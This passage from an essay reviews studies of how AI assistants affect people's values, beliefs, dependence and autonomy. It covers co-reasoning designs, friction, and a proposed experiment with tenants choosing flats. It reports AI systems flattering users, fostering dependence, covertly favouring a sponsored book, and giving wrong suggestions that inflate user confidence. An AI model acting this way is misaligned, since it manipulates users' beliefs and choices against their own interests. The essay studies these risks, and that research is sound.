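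A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for such distortion. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Sometimes the harm was visible, as when users sent a personal message that the AI had written for them and came back regretting it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

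Sharma and colleagues found no clear case in which someone had actually made a value judgement that wasn't their own. Such cases would be hard to find, because a person who has adopted the AI's values and is happy with them has no reason to complain in the chat. Frankfurt wouldn't count this as a loss of autonomy, and nobody could tell from a transcript alone whether Christman should.

Under the study's rating scheme, a conversation counted as free of value distortion if the AI helped a user clarify their own values and offered several perspectives. This definition is sensible, but it means the study can't show whether helping people clarify their values also changes those values. The ratings were also fairly rough, since the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings in over 95% of cases, but the scale had only four levels.

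Distortion was more likely when users had difficulty functioning without the AI or treated it as an authority. In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe risks than to conversations in general. Training on such ratings could therefore reward dependence as well as flattery.

Sharma and colleagues consider deference, such as a patient's to a doctor, disempowering only if it leads people to false beliefs or to judgements and actions that don't fit their values. This view is reasonable for a tenant who lets her assistant choose a flat because she finds flats boring. Oshana might still object if the tenant could no longer manage without the assistant.

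In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied 2,302 people in the UK. Those in the advice groups talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and 75% later said they had followed its advice. Well-being rose briefly, but after two to three weeks the advice groups were no better off than people who had chatted about something casual.

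GPT-4o's role was to give advice, so the trial didn't test covert persuasion or an AI trying to learn people's preferences. The 75% figure is self-reported, and some of those people would have done the same thing anyway. Still, most people said they followed personal advice that brought them no lasting benefit, which is a reason not to treat acceptance as a sign that the advice suited them.

None of this shows that using AI makes people dependent over time. Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

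### When the AI is trying to learn

There is much less evidence about AI systems that set out to learn what people want. Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested whether AI agents could work out people's wishes and make deals they would be happy with. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained for them for a week. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that stronger models got better deals, but that people with weaker ones didn't notice they were losing out. The employees lacked the information to judge how well an agent had served their preferences, even though nobody was changing those preferences.

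The studies of clarifying questions described earlier had mixed results. Interviews with GPT-4 didn't shift people's answers on average, while two balanced questions seemed to make people check a recommendation less carefully. An AI that only asked questions would probably move people less than the one that argued for a coin toss, but we can't tell from the persuasion experiments how much less. An AI can also favour one answer without anyone intending it to.

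### Making people take part in the reasoning

*Co-reasoning* designs are meant to protect people's judgement by making them do part of the thinking. The AI may ask for the user's view first, ask questions instead of giving conclusions, or add friction, such as a delay before it answers.

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Valdemar Danry and colleagues asked 204 people whether the reasoning in statements on divisive subjects was valid. Some participants got an AI's explanation of what was wrong with a statement, while others got a question that led them towards the flaw. Those who got questions were better at spotting bad reasoning than those who got explanations or no help. However, the questions partly worked as hints, because the AI already had information about which statements were flawed. An assistant that hasn't yet identified what the tenant wants can't give her hints of that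 kind, and if it relies on a guess, its hints will favour that guess.

A larger trial shows how friction can prevent dependence. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems in practice than students without one, but scored 17% lower in an exam where nobody had AI. A tutor version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed this harm, though its students did no better in the exam than those who had never used AI. The hints may not be the only reason the harm shrank, because the tutor also had teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes.

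Business strategy is closer to choosing a flat, because it involves goals as well as facts. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes Aristotle, an AI "copilot" for people making strategic decisions. Its trial compares how Aristotle, general AI assistance and no AI affect people's beliefs, theories and confidence. These outcomes can show whether people reason better, but not whether they are reasoning towards their own goal or one that someone else gave them.

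Making people answer first or wait for an AI's answer reduces their reliance on it, but also burdens them. When Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. If developers added these steps everywhere, the people least inclined to use them might be annoyed without gaining much protection.

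The burden of deliberation matters to autonomy itself, because people can decide which parts of their lives deserve thought. A tenant who wants a decent flat by Friday and would rather spend her evenings practising the cello is still governing her own life. Forcing her to deliberate at length about quiet and commuting would replace her priorities with the designer's.

But a quick answer can also take away the hesitation she needed. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When an AI offered deliberately wrong suggestions, far fewer people said they didn't know. Participants' accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. The questions were factual, but if something similar happens with preferences,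 an assistant could make an undecided tenant sound decided just by suggesting an answer.

Co-reasoning can still steer people. IT之家 reports that the researchers who ran the experiment with analysts suggest two remedies, asking for the user's view first and presenting the strongest case for each side. Asking first would protect people only weakly by itself, since analysts who had already taken a side often switched anyway, but it would at least leave a record of what the person thought beforehand.

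Presenting both sides looks more promising, because the tenant would hear the case for the commute whichever way the coin landed. The AI could still argue one side better than the other, but some of that unevenness is easy to measure. In the Princeton study, the models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others when they tried to persuade openly, and 29 more when they tried to hide the persuasion. An auditor could also compare the lengths of an assistant's descriptions of flats, though equal length wouldn't guarantee equal quality.

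Users may not choose the assistant that challenges them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 95 people explained why they preferred a particular AI adviser, and 31 of them said it matched their own views or choices. This fits the earlier finding that people rated a flattering model's answers more highly.

A better test of co-reasoning would put real tenants in the analysts' position. Researchers could record what each tenant wanted at the start, then randomly assign each assistant to favour a quiet flat or a short commute. Half the assistants would argue only for their assigned side, and half would present both. Before anyone signed a lease, the researchers would tell the tenants that the assistant's leaning had been chosen at random and ask whether they still wanted the same flat.
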